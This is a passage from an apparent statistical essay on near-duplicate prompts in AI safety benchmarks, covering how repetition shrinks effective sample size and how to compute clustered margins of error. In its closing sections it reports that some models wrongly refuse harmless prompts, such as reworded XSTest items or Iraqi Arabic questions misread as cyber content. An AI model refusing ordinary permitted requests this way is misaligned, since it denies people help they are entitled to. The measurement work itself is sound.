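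These estimates are rough because the table counts the prompts left after both deduplication and a later filter. That filter removes prompts that did not elicit an unsafe response from a set of test models, and the team also uses it to control the size of the benchmark.

Without the later filter, 69,436 prompts remained. According to the paper, nearly two million texts went into deduplication, so that stage may have removed over 95% of them. Such a high rate would be weak evidence of duplication within any one benchmark, because the pool merges datasets that borrow from each other. For example, it includes both Do-Not-Answer and SALAD-Bench, which took 189 of its questions from Do-Not-Answer.

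### FUSE: 38 redundant queries out of 200

The redundancy check in *FUSE* is much closer to what a reader of leaf scores needs, because it compares the prompts in one set with each other. The set contains 200 open-ended chemistry and biology queries, which *FUSE* uses to measure how harmful a model's answers are. The team compared all 19,900 pairs by Jaccard similarity on eight-character sequences. At a cutoff of 0.80, 38 queries were redundant, leaving 162.

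All 38 redundant queries came from ProtocolQA, a set of questions from the biology benchmark LAB-Bench. Its 66 queries formed 28 groups. The largest groups had 12, 9 and 7 queries, and 18 groups were single queries with no match above the cutoff. The 134 queries from the three other sources had no matches above the cutoff either. The redundancy rate was therefore 19% overall, but 58% in ProtocolQA and zero in the other sources.

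No two queries were identical after normalisation. The check compared wording, so it could miss reworded requests. FUSE did not check for repeats within its 3,773 multiple-choice questions or its 298 multi-turn scenarios.

The team estimates that a margin of error that treats all 200 queries as independent is too narrow by a factor of

√(200/162) = 1.11

so a margin of 5 points should be about 5.6. This calculation depends only on the number of groups, not on their sizes. In a plain average, though, the group of 12 has 12 times the weight of a single query. If a model's results were identical within every group, the correct factor would be about 1.56, and the margin would grow from 5 points to 7.8. If results within a group were no more alike than results across groups, no correction would be needed.

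FUSE also recalculated its scores, counting each group as one query. The table shows how this affected the non-compliance rate, which is the share of queries that a model refused or answered with an empty response.

| Model | All 200 queries | Each group counted once |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 23.0% | 28.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 18.0% | 22.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.0% | 13.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 10.5% | 10.9% |
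| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Models nearly always answered the repeated queries. Claude Opus 4.5 failed to answer 46 of the 200 queries, and the adjusted rate implies that none of those 46 was a repeated query. The repeats therefore lowered its rate of unanswered queries by more than 5 percentage points, although near-duplicates need not shift an average. The order of the models hardly changed. On a measure that combines how often a model answers with how harmful its answers are, the rankings before and after the adjustment had a correlation of 0.99.

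### AdvBench and the questions SALAD-Bench took from it

*Intent Laundering* (Golchin and Wetter, 2026) found that over 45% of the 520 items in AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, are near-identical to at least one other at a similarity of 0.95.

SALAD-Bench took 359 of its base questions from AdvBench, but this doesn't show how many duplicates came with them. Li and colleagues ran a duplicate filter on the collected questions, and it may have removed most repeats. The 359 may not all come from those 520 items either, since Li and colleagues list AdvBench's size as about 1,100. Even if every AdvBench duplicate survived, the effect on the whole benchmark would be small, because the 359 questions are only 1.7% of the base set. The effect on a single leaf could be larger if many of these questions ended up there.

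### Counts from other subjects

Benchmarks outside safety show how much the rate of duplication can vary between categories, though not how repetitive safety prompts are. *UGMathBench* (2025), a set of undergraduate mathematics problems, removed similar problems within each subject. Its builders set a separate cutoff for each subject after looking at the problems.

| Subject | Cutoff | Before | After | Removed |
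|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 0.86 | 4,663 | 583 | 87% |
| Arithmetic | 0.92 | 845 | 322 | 62% |
| Number theory | 0.92 | 68 | 46 | 32% |
| Set theory and logic | 0.96 | 94 | 69 | 27% |

Some of this variation comes from the different cutoffs, but arithmetic and number theory used the same cutoff and still differed by 30 percentage points. Arithmetic also started with 12 times as many problems, so each problem had more chances to match another. A safety benchmark with leaves of 86 and 964 questions could show similar differences, so even an accurate average for the whole benchmark might be a poor estimate for any one leaf.

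*CapProbe* (2026) used software to write 50,902 questions about regions of images. A first pass compared all the questions about each image and removed 3,268 (6%) at a similarity cutoff of 0.90. A second pass compared only questions about the same region and removed another 8,507 (18% of those left). A region is a narrow topic, much like a fine risk category, so the higher rate is consistent with narrow topics producing more repetition. But the second pass also used a lower cutoff, 0.85, which would have found more matches anyway.

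*SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a cleaned-up version of a factual quiz for language models, has a much lower rate. Its builders removed 7% of 3,095 questions at a cutoff of 0.77, then used TF-IDF to find questions with very similar wording and reviewed those by hand. The original quiz had 119 questions about when various Colombian towns were founded. They are not near-duplicates in the sense of making the same request, since each has a different answer, but they test a very narrow kind of knowledge. Most people would probably call the safety equivalent, requests for fake reviews of 119 different cafés, repetitive.

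*DevBench* (2026), a programming benchmark, reports the average similarity among all items generated from the same instruction, which is the closest existing measurement to the check needed for fine risk categories. The average TF-IDF similarity was 0.094 overall and 0.159 in the least varied group, and the benchmark's builders take this as evidence that the items are distinct.

However, average similarity can be low even when many prompts are copies. Suppose a leaf contains 20 prompts, made up of five requests that each appear four times word for word. Only 30 of the 190 pairs are identical, so if the five requests share no words, the average similarity is 0.158. That is close to the figure for DevBench's least varied group, yet 15 of the 20 prompts are redundant. The number of prompts that have a close match would be more informative than the average.

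### Why the percentages can't be ranked

The table lists what each team compared and counted.

| Prompts or questions | Compared with | Similarity cutoff | What the share counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024, in Zhu and colleagues | Texts from other datasets | Probably 0.75, embeddings | Prompts filtered out as similar | 40% |
| Harm queries in *FUSE* | Each other | 0.80, eight-character sequences | Extra copies beyond one per group | 19% |
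| AdvBench, in Golchin and Wetter | Each other | 0.95 | Items with at least one match | Over 45% |
| *CapProbe* | Same image, then same region | 0.90, then 0.85, embeddings | Questions removed | 23% |
| *SimpleQA Verified* | Each other | 0.77, embeddings | Questions removed | 7% |
| Algebra in *UGMathBench* | Same subject | 0.86, embeddings | Problems removed | 87% |

A benchmark's duplication rate depends on whether it counts only extra copies or every prompt with a match. A pair of matching prompts contains one extra copy but two prompts with a match. FUSE has 38 extra copies, or 19%, but 48 of its queries belong to a group of two or more. Its rate would therefore be 24% under the rule used for AdvBench, which counts every prompt with a match. Counting only extra copies would lower AdvBench's 45% to about 23% if all its duplicates came in pairs, but would leave it near 45% if they formed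 a few large groups.

The cutoffs are no easier to compare, since 0.77 on one embedding model may be stricter than 0.85 on another.

### The leaves of SALAD-Bench and AIR-Bench

Research on safety benchmarks has mostly examined their coverage. In *Surfacing Semantic Orthogonality Across Model Safety Benchmarks*, Bennion, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) grouped the prompts of five safety benchmarks by meaning and identified six broad kinds of harm. This shows which subjects each benchmark favours, but not how many prompts are near-duplicates, since two prompts about privacy can make different requests. Yu and colleagues assessed AIR 2024 for coverage, measurement of risk and connection to real use, but did not include repetition as a separate category. Llewellyn's team clustered similar prompts, but in four other sets of adversarial prompts.

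Most of the repetition in AIR-Bench follows from its design, because an average leaf category of 18 prompts contains at most six distinct requests. Nobody has reported how many of those six overlap.

The way Zeng and colleagues wrote their prompts could have raised or lowered that number. They had language models write prompts, edited them by hand, and then gave the edited prompts back to the models as examples for writing more. Models given examples tend to write similar scenarios, but the instructions asked for different situations, and each prompt typically went through two or three rounds of editing. In a fine risk category on deciding who qualifies for credit, the intended situations included mortgages, small business loans and personal credit lines. Readers could disagree about whether these are three requests or one request with the type of loan changed.

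The amount of duplication in SALAD-Bench is harder to infer from its design. Using one instruction for every leaf makes repetition likely, but the duplicate filter removed an unknown amount of it. Rates from other benchmarks vary too widely to provide an estimate. An average leaf of 323 questions would contain about 300 distinct questions if it were as repetitive as the original factual quiz, but about 40 if it were as repetitive as the algebra problems. The filter makes the higher number more plausible, but there is no good way to say how much more.

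## How repetition reduces the effective sample size

To judge a leaf's score, a reader needs to know both how many near-duplicates the leaf contains and how similarly the model responds to them. An extra wording counts as a new test if the model's response to one wording doesn't help predict its response to the next, but adds nothing if the model always treats the wordings alike. Real results usually fall between these extremes, and a formula that survey statisticians have used for decades converts them into an effective sample size.

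### The variance of an average

A prompt's result is 1 if the model refuses and 0 if it doesn't. If the model refuses a share p of all such requests, the variance (a measure of spread) of a single result is p(1 − p), which is largest at p = 0.5. The average of n independent results has a variance of p(1 − p)/n. The square root of that variance is the standard error, and a 95% margin of error is about 1.96 standard errors either way.

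Related results need an extra term. The variance of a sum is the sum of the separate variances plus a covariance for every pair of results, counted in both orders. Suppose the n prompts form equal clusters of size m, and results from different clusters are unrelated. Let r be the correlation between two results from the same cluster. This is the intraclass correlation, which is 0 if results are no more alike within a cluster than across clusters, and 1 if they are identical within each cluster. Every prompt has m − 1 partners, so there are n(m − 1) related pairs, each with a covariance of r × p(1 − p). Dividing the total by n² gives

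Var(average) = p(1 − p)/n × [1 + (m − 1)r]

The part in square brackets is the design effect, the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance. The effective sample size is therefore

n_eff = n / [1 + (m − 1)r]

Large clusters greatly reduce the effective sample size even when r is small. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the formula to safety prompts built from templates and paraphrases. With r = 0.1, clusters of 10 prompts give a design effect of 1.9. Clusters of 25 give 3.4, which makes the effective sample less than a third of the nominal one.

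There is also a limit to how much rewording can add to the effective sample size. A cluster of m prompts is equivalent to m / [1 + (m − 1)r] independent prompts, which approaches 1/r as m grows. At r = 0.7, a request is never equivalent to more than about 1.4 independent prompts, however many versions of it the builder writes.

### A leaf with six requests in three wordings

An average AIR-Bench leaf has about six base prompts, each in three wordings. Suppose a model refuses 9 of the 18 prompts. The table shows how the precision of that 50% refusal rate depends on r.

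| r | Design effect | Effective sample size | Normal margin of error | Normal interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 18 | 23 points | 27–73% | 29–71% |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 7.5 | 36 points | 14–86% | 21–79% |
| 1 | 3 | 6 | 40 points | 10–90% | 19–81% |

Even 18 independent prompts would provide little information about the true rate. At r = 0.7, the score is compatible with a model that refuses either most or few requests of this kind.

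The normal intervals assume that the average follows a bell curve, which is a poor approximation for samples this small. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested such intervals on simulated benchmarks where they knew the true score. With 100 independent questions, intervals meant to contain the true score 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time, and smaller sets did worse. They recommend the Wilson interval, which for an observed rate p̂ and z = 1.96 is

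[p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

The normal and Wilson intervals differ most near 0% and 100%, where many safety scores lie. If a model refuses all 18 prompts, the normal interval has zero width, as if the true rate were certainly 100%. The Wilson interval starts at 82% if the prompts are independent, and at 61% if they carry only as much information as six independent ones.

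Wilson's formula is for independent results, so the middle row of the table is only a rough guide. Kaur describes using an effective sample size in such formulas as a first-order heuristic and recommends a beta-binomial model, in which each cluster has its own refusal rate that varies around the overall rate. The larger the parameter d, the closer the cluster rates are to the overall rate, and the intraclass correlation is 1/(1 + d). Bowyer and colleagues tried several methods on clustered questions, and only a Bayesian version of this model had the right coverage at every sample size, so it is the better choice for a leaf with three wordings of each request.

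Repetition also makes a result with no failures less reassuring. Suppose a model gives harmful help with 10% of requests in a category. It would pass all 18 independent prompts 15% of the time, since 0.9¹⁸ = 0.15. If the 18 prompts were six requests, each repeated three times, it would pass them all 53% of the time.

### What a gap between two leaves means

If a model refuses 65% of prompts in one leaf and 35% in another, the 30-point gap does not establish that the second is a weak spot, because it can be within the margin of error even when the prompts are independent. The margin for the difference between two separate averages is larger than the margin for either one, by a factor of √2 if the two are equally precise. For two leaves like the one above, with rates near 50%, it is 33 points for independent prompts, 51 points at r = 0.7 and 57 points at r = 1.

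When a developer searches hundreds of leaves for the worst one, the lowest scores may also be due to chance. If a model's true refusal rate were exactly 50% in all 314 leaves, and each leaf contained six independent requests, the chance of refusing none of the six would be 1 in 64. About five leaves would therefore score 0% by luck, and about five more would score 100%. A developer could spend weeks trying to fix the leaves that scored 0%, even though the model does no worse on them than on the others. With 18 independent prompts per leaf, such scores would almost never occur.

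Broader categories are much safer to compare. At r = 0.7, ten of these leaves pooled together have an effective size of 75 and a margin of about 11 points, as long as they don't reuse the same scenarios. For all 5,694 prompts, repetition widens the margin only from 1.3 to 2.0 points, so the overall AIR-Bench score loses little precision, but repetition makes the scores of individual leaves nearly unusable on their own.

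### Estimating the correlation from responses

The value of r has to come from a model's results. The usual method compares two quantities from the analysis of variance. The between-cluster mean square, MS_B, is the variance of the cluster averages multiplied by m. The within-cluster mean square, MS_W, measures how much results vary inside clusters. Then

r = (MS_B − MS_W) / [MS_B + (m − 1)MS_W]

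If clusters differ in size, a kind of average cluster size replaces m. *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative* (2026), a study of language models that check an AI agent's actions, uses (n − Σm_c²/n)/(k − 1), where m_c is the size of cluster c and k is the number of clusters.

The table applies the formula to three invented sets of results for the 18-prompt leaf. Each set has nine refusals, so all three would have the same published score.

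| Refusals out of 3 for each request | MS_B | MS_W | r | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 3, 0, 0, 0 | 0.90 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| 3, 3, 2, 1, 0, 0 | 0.63 | 0.11 | 0.61 | 8.1 |
| 3, 2, 2, 1, 1, 0 | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 13.3 |

Each row differs from the one above by only two responses, but the estimate falls from 1 to 0.61 and then to 0.18. One leaf is clearly too small to estimate r. If the model refuses everything, both mean squares are zero, so r cannot be estimated.

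Pooling many leaves helps, but the calculation has to compare each result with its own leaf's average. Otherwise, if a model refuses everything in one leaf and nothing in another, the difference between the leaves will look like similarity within clusters. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people chatbots name in their answers, avoids this by calculating design effects separately for its two groups of prompts. In that study, four models answered each of 120 prompts five times, and the 20 responses to a prompt had a moderate correlation (r = 0.258). The 2,400 responses were therefore equivalent to about 407 independent ones.

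The correlation r also depends on the model, so a benchmark doesn't have a single effective sample size. In *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative*, r for one set of 31 items in 17 clusters ranged from 0 to 0.60 across models and settings, so the effective sample size ranged from 31 down to 21.

A published r is worth checking against the raw results. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of industrial maintenance knowledge, has 6,690 questions generated from 118 expert rules. In 5,180 of them, about 44 per rule, the model must pick the option that fits a rule. For these questions, the paper reports an average r of 0.896 and an effective size of about 130. If r were that high, a model should get all the questions for most rules right or all of them wrong, but this happened for only 7.3% of the combinations of rule and model. Accuracy varied across rules with a standard deviation of about 0.22,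 which for a model with 75% accuracy implies an r of about 0.25 and an effective size of about 450. The reported margins of error are 3.2 times as wide as they would be for independent questions, which implies a similar effective size of about 500. The likely reason for the high published r is that the calculation compared the spread of rule averages with the small sampling error of those averages, when it should have used the variance of single questions. Repetition still removes about nine-tenths of the nominal sample, but an effective size of 450 is more than three times the reported 130.

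### Clusters of different sizes

Unequal clusters reduce precision further, because a plain average gives the largest ones the most weight. Suppose all the prompts in a cluster get the same result, so r = 1. The average is then a weighted average of k independent results with weights m_c/n, and its variance is p(1 − p) × Σm_c²/n². The effective sample size is therefore

n_eff = n² / Σm_c²

In the invented leaf of 200 generated prompts, 5 scenarios carry 80% of the probability and 45 share the rest. Each common scenario appears about 32 times. Allowing for random variation in the counts, the 5 common scenarios contribute about 5,250 to the sum of squared counts on average, and the 45 rare ones about 75. The effective size is 200²/5,330, or about 7.5. This leaf is no more precise than the 18-prompt leaf with r = 0.7.

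Generating more prompts hardly raises the effective sample size, which is about 5.8 with 20 prompts, 7.5 with 200 and 7.6 with 400. Its upper limit is 1/Σpᵢ² = 7.8, where pᵢ is the probability of scenario i. The number of distinct scenarios in the leaf keeps rising, from about 9 to 32 to 42, but most of them have too little weight in the average to affect it much.

When r, the correlation between results on prompts in the same near-duplicate cluster, is below 1, the design effect is 1 + (Σm_c²/n − 1)r, where m_c is the number of prompts in cluster c and n is the total number of prompts. With r = 0.3, the same 200 prompts give as much information as about 23 independent prompts.

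### Cluster-robust standard errors

A separate estimate of r isn't necessary if each prompt has a cluster label. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors, a method from the social sciences that takes the correlations directly from the results. Writing s_{i,c} for the result on prompt i in cluster c, and s̄ for the overall average, the formula is

SE_clustered = √[SE² + (1/n²) Σ_c Σ_i Σ_{j≠i} (s_{i,c} − s̄)(s_{j,c} − s̄)]

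SE is the ordinary standard error. The triple sum covers every pair of prompts within each cluster, multiplying the two results' deviations from the average. The product is positive and increases the error when both results are on the same side of the average, and is negative and reduces it when they are on opposite sides. When results within clusters are unrelated, the products roughly cancel and leave the ordinary error. Clusters can be any size, and r can differ between them.

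For the middle row of the earlier table, with refusals of 3, 3, 2, 1, 0 and 0, the formula gives a margin of error of 34 points, the same as when using the design effect with r = 0.61. Treating the 18 prompts as independent gives a margin of 23 points.

Miller, a researcher at Anthropic, calculated both kinds of error for three tests using the company's models. The last two columns below come from the ratios between the two errors and assume that the clusters in each test are equal in size.

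| Test | What a cluster shares | Average cluster | Clustered error ÷ ordinary error | Design effect | Approximate r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | A reading passage | 16.4 questions | 3.05 | 9.3 | 0.54 |
| MGSM | A maths problem, in ten languages | 10 questions | 1.88 | 3.5 | 0.28 |
| RACE-H | A reading passage | 3.3 questions | 1.10 | 1.2 | 0.09 |

MGSM is the closest of the three to a benchmark with reworded prompts, since each cluster is one problem in different languages. Its r of 0.28 is well below 1, perhaps because models are better at some languages than others. But solving a maths problem and refusing a request are different behaviours, so a safety benchmark needs its own estimate.

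The method works best with many clusters. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations, clustered normal intervals were still too narrow for small samples, so they suit a broad category with hundreds of base prompts better than a fine category with six. The intervals also account only for labelled repeats, so they miss accidental ones. The calculation is easy for benchmarks that have labels, and *evalci* (2026), a free Python library, implements it for tables of prompt-level results.

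### Comparing two models on the same prompts

To compare two models on the same prompts, Miller recommends calculating the difference between their results on each prompt and applying the clustered formula to those differences. This is because some prompts are easy for almost any model to refuse and others are hard, and taking the difference cancels out much of this shared difficulty.

Suppose model B refuses every prompt that model A refuses, plus three more of the 18, a gap of 17 percentage points. The margin of error for that gap depends on how the three prompts are distributed among the groups of near-duplicates.

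| Where the three extra refusals fall | Margin if prompts are independent | Margin with clustered differences |
|---|---|---|
| All three wordings of one request | 17 points | 30 points |
| One wording of each of three requests | 17 points | 13 points |

In the first case, the whole gap comes from one request, which is weak evidence that model B is safer in general. In the second, model B does better on three separate requests, perhaps because it handles dialect better, and the margin is smaller than it would be for independent prompts. Both clustered margins are rough because there are only six clusters, but they show that the correction can either widen or narrow the margin.

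Each model's own design effect can be the wrong correction when comparing models on the same prompts. Two models that behave identically on every prompt can each have r = 1, yet their differences are all zero. *Who Gets Named* makes the same point about its four models. They all answered the same prompts, so clustering by prompt makes comparisons between the models more precise, and the usual design effect "would correct in the wrong direction".

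Accounting for clusters of related questions can change which gaps in a ranking a test is large enough to detect. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) studied the top ten models on a public leaderboard for MMLU-Pro, a test with 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. Kotawala checked whether the test was large enough to detect each gap between neighbouring models 80% of the time. It was too small for four of the nine gaps when the questions were treated as independent, and for six when they were clustered by subject.

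Even a small correlation between questions on the same subject can greatly increase the number of questions needed to compare two models. The models ranked fourth and fifth differed by 6.6 points, which would take 432 independent questions to detect. The intraclass correlation of their differences was 0.036, but with about 859 questions per subject, this produced a design effect of 31.5. That raised the required number to 13,621, more than the whole test contains.

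The result also depends on which clusters are used. When Kotawala split each subject in two, the test was too small to resolve five of the nine gaps. When the clusters were four bands of difficulty, it was too small to resolve any of them. Those bands are a less natural choice than subjects because they came from the models' own scores, but the difference shows why reports of a clustered margin should state what the clusters are. In *DiagnosticIQ*, the rules are obvious clusters, and the top two models can't be separated with or without clustering. The p-value, the chance of a gap at least that large if the models were equally good, rises from 0.15 when questions are treated as independent to 0.51 when each rule counts as one observation.

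### When repetition shifts the average

A wider margin of error is enough only if the repeated requests are typical. The relationship follows from the definition of a weighted average. If the model refuses a share p_c of the prompts in cluster c, then

plain average = average of p_c over clusters + Cov(m_c, p_c)/m̄

where m̄ is the average cluster size and Cov is the covariance between the size of a cluster and its refusal rate. If the two are unrelated, the last term is zero on average. If the large clusters are also the ones that the model refuses most, the plain average is too high as a description of the separate requests.

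In the leaf of 200 prompts, suppose the five common scenarios make up 80% of the prompts and the model refuses them 95% of the time, while it refuses the other 45 scenarios 60% of the time. The plain average is 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 60 = 88%. Counting all 50 scenarios equally gives 63.5%. Generating another 10,000 prompts with the same mix of scenarios would keep the score near 88%.

The right average depends on its purpose. Equal weights suit a developer who wants to know how many kinds of request the model can handle. A forecast of failures in real use needs weights that match how often users make each kind of request. The plain average weights each kind by how often the generator produced it, and there is no reason to expect those weights to suit either purpose.

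*FUSE* found such a shift in its harm queries, where models nearly always answered the repeated ones. *Video-Index* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found signs of it on a larger scale in an audit of 115 multiple-choice video benchmarks. The audit weighted each question by 1 divided by the size of its duplicate cluster, so that every cluster counted once. This moved accuracy by more than 1% on 93 benchmarks. Some of those shifts are probably chance, because the samples had a few hundred questions and any reweighting moves an average a little, even if large clusters are no easier than small ones. The result shows that scores are sensitive to repetition, but it is weaker evidence that repetition moves them in a consistent direction.

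### Inferring clusters from prompts and results

The study by Llewellyn and colleagues, first released in October 2025 and revised in 2026, tackles the case where nobody has labelled the clusters. It begins by testing whether benchmark prompts cluster at all. For this it uses the Hopkins statistic, which compares two sets of distances in the space of embeddings. One set runs from randomly chosen prompts to their nearest neighbours (w). The other runs from points scattered evenly over the same region to the nearest prompt (u). The statistic is

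H = Σu / (Σu + Σw)

Evenly scattered prompts would give an H of about 0.5. Tightly clustered prompts have close neighbours and large gaps between groups, so H approaches 1. All 15 sets tested scored above 0.6, from 0.609 for copyright prompts in the safety benchmark HarmBench to 0.896 for world history questions in MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

These scores are weak evidence of near-duplicates. Text embeddings are never spread evenly through the embedding space, so almost any real collection would probably score above 0.5. GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, scored 0.707, higher than all three HarmBench sets. The test shows that prompts share topics and styles, as most people would expect.

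The second part of the study estimates scores with the method described earlier, which tries many groupings of the prompts and favours those that explain a model's results well. The method is Bayesian, meaning that it starts from broad assumptions and updates them using the results. Each cluster k has one success rate p_k, which could initially be anything from 0 to 1 with equal probability. If the prompts in that cluster succeed x times in N attempts, the updated distribution is

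p_k ~ Beta(1 + x, 1 + N − x)

The overall score is the plain average of the cluster rates, so each cluster counts once, whatever its size.

Llewellyn's team tried this on four sets of 36 to 64 prompts from Garak, a free tool for finding weaknesses in language models. The prompts in one set request JavaScript code to test whether the model relies on software packages that don't exist. Two older models with 2.8 billion parameters, Pythia and Mamba, answered every prompt 25 times. An answer counted as a success if the model did what the tester was trying to provoke.

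The number of prompts was 1.3 to 5.6 times the number of inferred clusters. The study describes this ratio as overcounting independent samples, but it differs from the design effect because it doesn't account for cluster sizes or how closely results agree within clusters. In the earlier leaf of 200 prompts with about 32 scenarios, the ratio would be about 6, while the variance of a plain average would be 27 times what 200 independent prompts would give.

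Repetition sometimes had a large effect on the scores. On 58 prompts about control codes for computer terminals, Mamba's success rate was 31% with every prompt counted equally, 26% with automatic clusters and 20% with clusters labelled by people. The difference between 31% and 20% is another example of large clusters shifting an average.

For those 58 prompts, the ordinary interval ran from 22% to 40%, and the new one was narrower, from 24% to 28%, even though fewer independent prompts should widen it. This is probably because the model estimates the average for the clusters in the benchmark and has no term for other clusters that the builder could have chosen. With 25 runs per prompt, it estimates those rates quite precisely. Its intervals therefore apply only to the prompts in the benchmark, and anyone who wants to generalise to unwritten requests needs wider ones.

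The assumption that all prompts in a cluster share one success rate can also be tested. If it held, their observed rates would differ only by chance. With a true rate near 41% and 25 runs per prompt, a prompt's observed rate would typically be about 8 points from the true rate. When Llewellyn and colleagues used their method to predict results on unseen prompts, the average error for Mamba on a set of translation prompts was 21.7 points with automatic clusters and 18.9 with human labels. Some of the excess comes from small clusters, which provide little data for prediction, but an error this large suggests that prompts in the same cluster often had different success rates. Clustering worked much better on the control code prompts, where it cut the error from 45.5 points to 12.2. The team suggests letting rates vary within clusters as a future extension, which would bring the method closer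 to the beta-binomial model.

### Diversity counts from embeddings

Some measures produce a number that resembles an effective sample size without using any model's results. The best known is the Vendi score, which Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, adapted from a measure of biodiversity. It starts with a table K of the similarity between every two of n items, with 1s on the diagonal. The eigenvalues of K/n, written λ₁ to λₙ, describe how the collection divides into separate directions of variation, and they add up to 1. The score is

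VS = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ)

The score is n when all n items are completely dissimilar and 1 when they are all identical. Twenty prompts that make five unrelated requests, each appearing four times, have five eigenvalues of 0.2 and a score of 5.

Song and colleagues used the Vendi score in their audit of video benchmarks. For each pair of items, they multiplied the similarity of the videos by the similarity of the questions. They then calculated the score, which they call the "effective size", for samples of 200 items. The median was 32, and 39 benchmarks scored 20 or less. If 32 were literally the sample size, the margin of error on a 50% score would widen from 7 points to 17.

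The Vendi score can't be read as an effective sample size, because it doesn't measure how models respond. Suppose 20 prompts make distinct requests about fake reviews and, because they share a topic, every pair has a similarity of 0.6. Their Vendi score is 5.9, nearly the same as for the five requests copied four times. Yet a model's results on the 20 requests could be unrelated, in which case the effective sample size would be 20.

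The number also depends on choices unrelated to precision. Squaring every similarity keeps the pairs in the same order but raises the score of those 20 prompts from 5.9 to 11.7. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) introduces a family of scores that differ in how much weight they give to rare items. For a large leaf category with 5 common scenarios and 45 rare ones, and no similarity between scenarios, three of these scores are 50, 13 and 8. Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) compared 21 diversity measures in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* and noted that they can give substantially different scores for the same data.

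The 8 is close to the effective sample size of 7.5 for the 200-prompt leaf, and the match isn't a coincidence. That member of the family, of order 2, equals n² divided by the sum of all the squared similarities. If prompts in the same cluster have a similarity of 1 and all others have 0, this is n²/Σm_c², the formula for clusters with identical results. More generally, if all n results have the same variance, the effective sample size of their average is

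n_eff = n² / Σᵢ Σⱼ ρᵢⱼ

where ρᵢⱼ is the correlation between a model's results on prompts i and j. A diversity count can stand in for this only if similarity in meaning predicts how closely the results agree.

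## Whether similar prompts draw the same response

A model can respond differently to two prompts that mean almost the same thing, and every model can give the same response to two unrelated requests. Embeddings measure only how similar the texts are. The precision of a benchmark score depends on behavioural redundancy, which is how much prompts overlap in the responses they get from models, whatever their wording.

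### Overlap in text and overlap in behaviour

The invented results below show how each kind of overlap can occur without the other.

| Model | Fake praise for a café | The same request in dialect | A rejection letter that hides the real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Refuses | Helps | Refuses |
| B | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| C | Helps | Refuses | Helps |
| D | Helps | Helps | Helps |

The two café prompts are near-duplicates, but only models B and D give the same response to both. The correlation between the two columns is zero, so a model's response to one wording doesn't help predict its response to the other. Each of the four models responds to the café prompt the same way it responds to the rejection letter, though the two texts have almost nothing in common.

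Deleting the rejection-letter prompt because of this match would remove hiring from the benchmark. The two prompts may match only because models A and B are stricter than C and D. A fifth model that is strict about hiring but not about reviews would respond to them differently.

Correlation across models also differs from the intraclass correlation, which is calculated from one model's results. If some models are strict and others lenient, most prompts will correlate with each other across models, even if none are duplicates.

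### Five wordings of one request

Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, took 370 harmful requests from existing benchmarks and sent each to five models in its original wording and in four rewordings, including a paraphrase and a translation.

The mean refusal rate across the five models changed little with wording, staying between 75% and 82%. The rate of unsafe responses differed significantly from the rate for the original wording in only 6 of the 20 pairings of a model with a rewording, and in five of those six it was lower.

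Responses to individual requests changed more. Depending on the model, 5% to 13% of the requests got a safe response in the original wording and an unsafe one in at least one rewording. The table compares these percentages with those expected if the wordings were unrelated.

| Model | Unsafe in the worst single wording | Unsafe in at least one wording | Expected if wordings were independent | Approximate intraclass correlation |
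|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.5% | 16.8% | 37% | 0.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 20.0% | 25.1% | 58% | 0.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9% | 27.8% | 42% | 0.3 |

The last two columns are calculated from the published rates, and the correlations come from fitting a beta-binomial model to those rates. Five wordings of a request provide as much information as 1.3 independent requests if the correlation is 0.7, and as much as 2.3 if it is 0.3.

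These correlations are rough. They describe unsafe responses, not refusals, and the statistical model used to estimate them treats all five wordings as interchangeable. Three of the four rewordings also came from the same translation software, so they may be more alike than independently written ones. All five models tested date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may be more consistent.

Rewording a prompt can turn a refusal into an answer or an answer into a refusal. When Zhou and colleagues reworded 250 harmless prompts from XSTest, models answered the original but refused at least one rewording for 6–18% of them. Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025), in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, developed a measure of such contradictions between paraphrases. They found that a model's overall rate of wrongful refusals can hide these contradictions, and that stricter models are not always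 less consistent.

### Dialect and the AIR-Bench variants

AIR-Bench 2024 rewords its base prompts in ways that were expected to make them harder for safety-trained models to refuse. If that expectation was right, models should refuse the variants less often than the base prompts. However, the paper breaks down its main results by risk category, not by type of prompt. The correlation of 0.7 used earlier for an AIR-Bench leaf is therefore an assumption, although it falls within the range in the table above.

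Other studies suggest that the effect of dialect depends heavily on the model. In *Mizan* (2026), a benchmark of Iraqi Arabic, one model refused 6 of 50 harmless questions in dialect and none in standard Arabic. The refusal notices cited rules on cyber content, although one of the questions only asked what a common word meant. The other models refused none of the questions in either form. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B refused 42% of prompts in African American English and 39% in standard English, while two other models almost never refused. Llama's responses to many individual prompts could still have changed with dialect, even though the averages differ by only 3 points.

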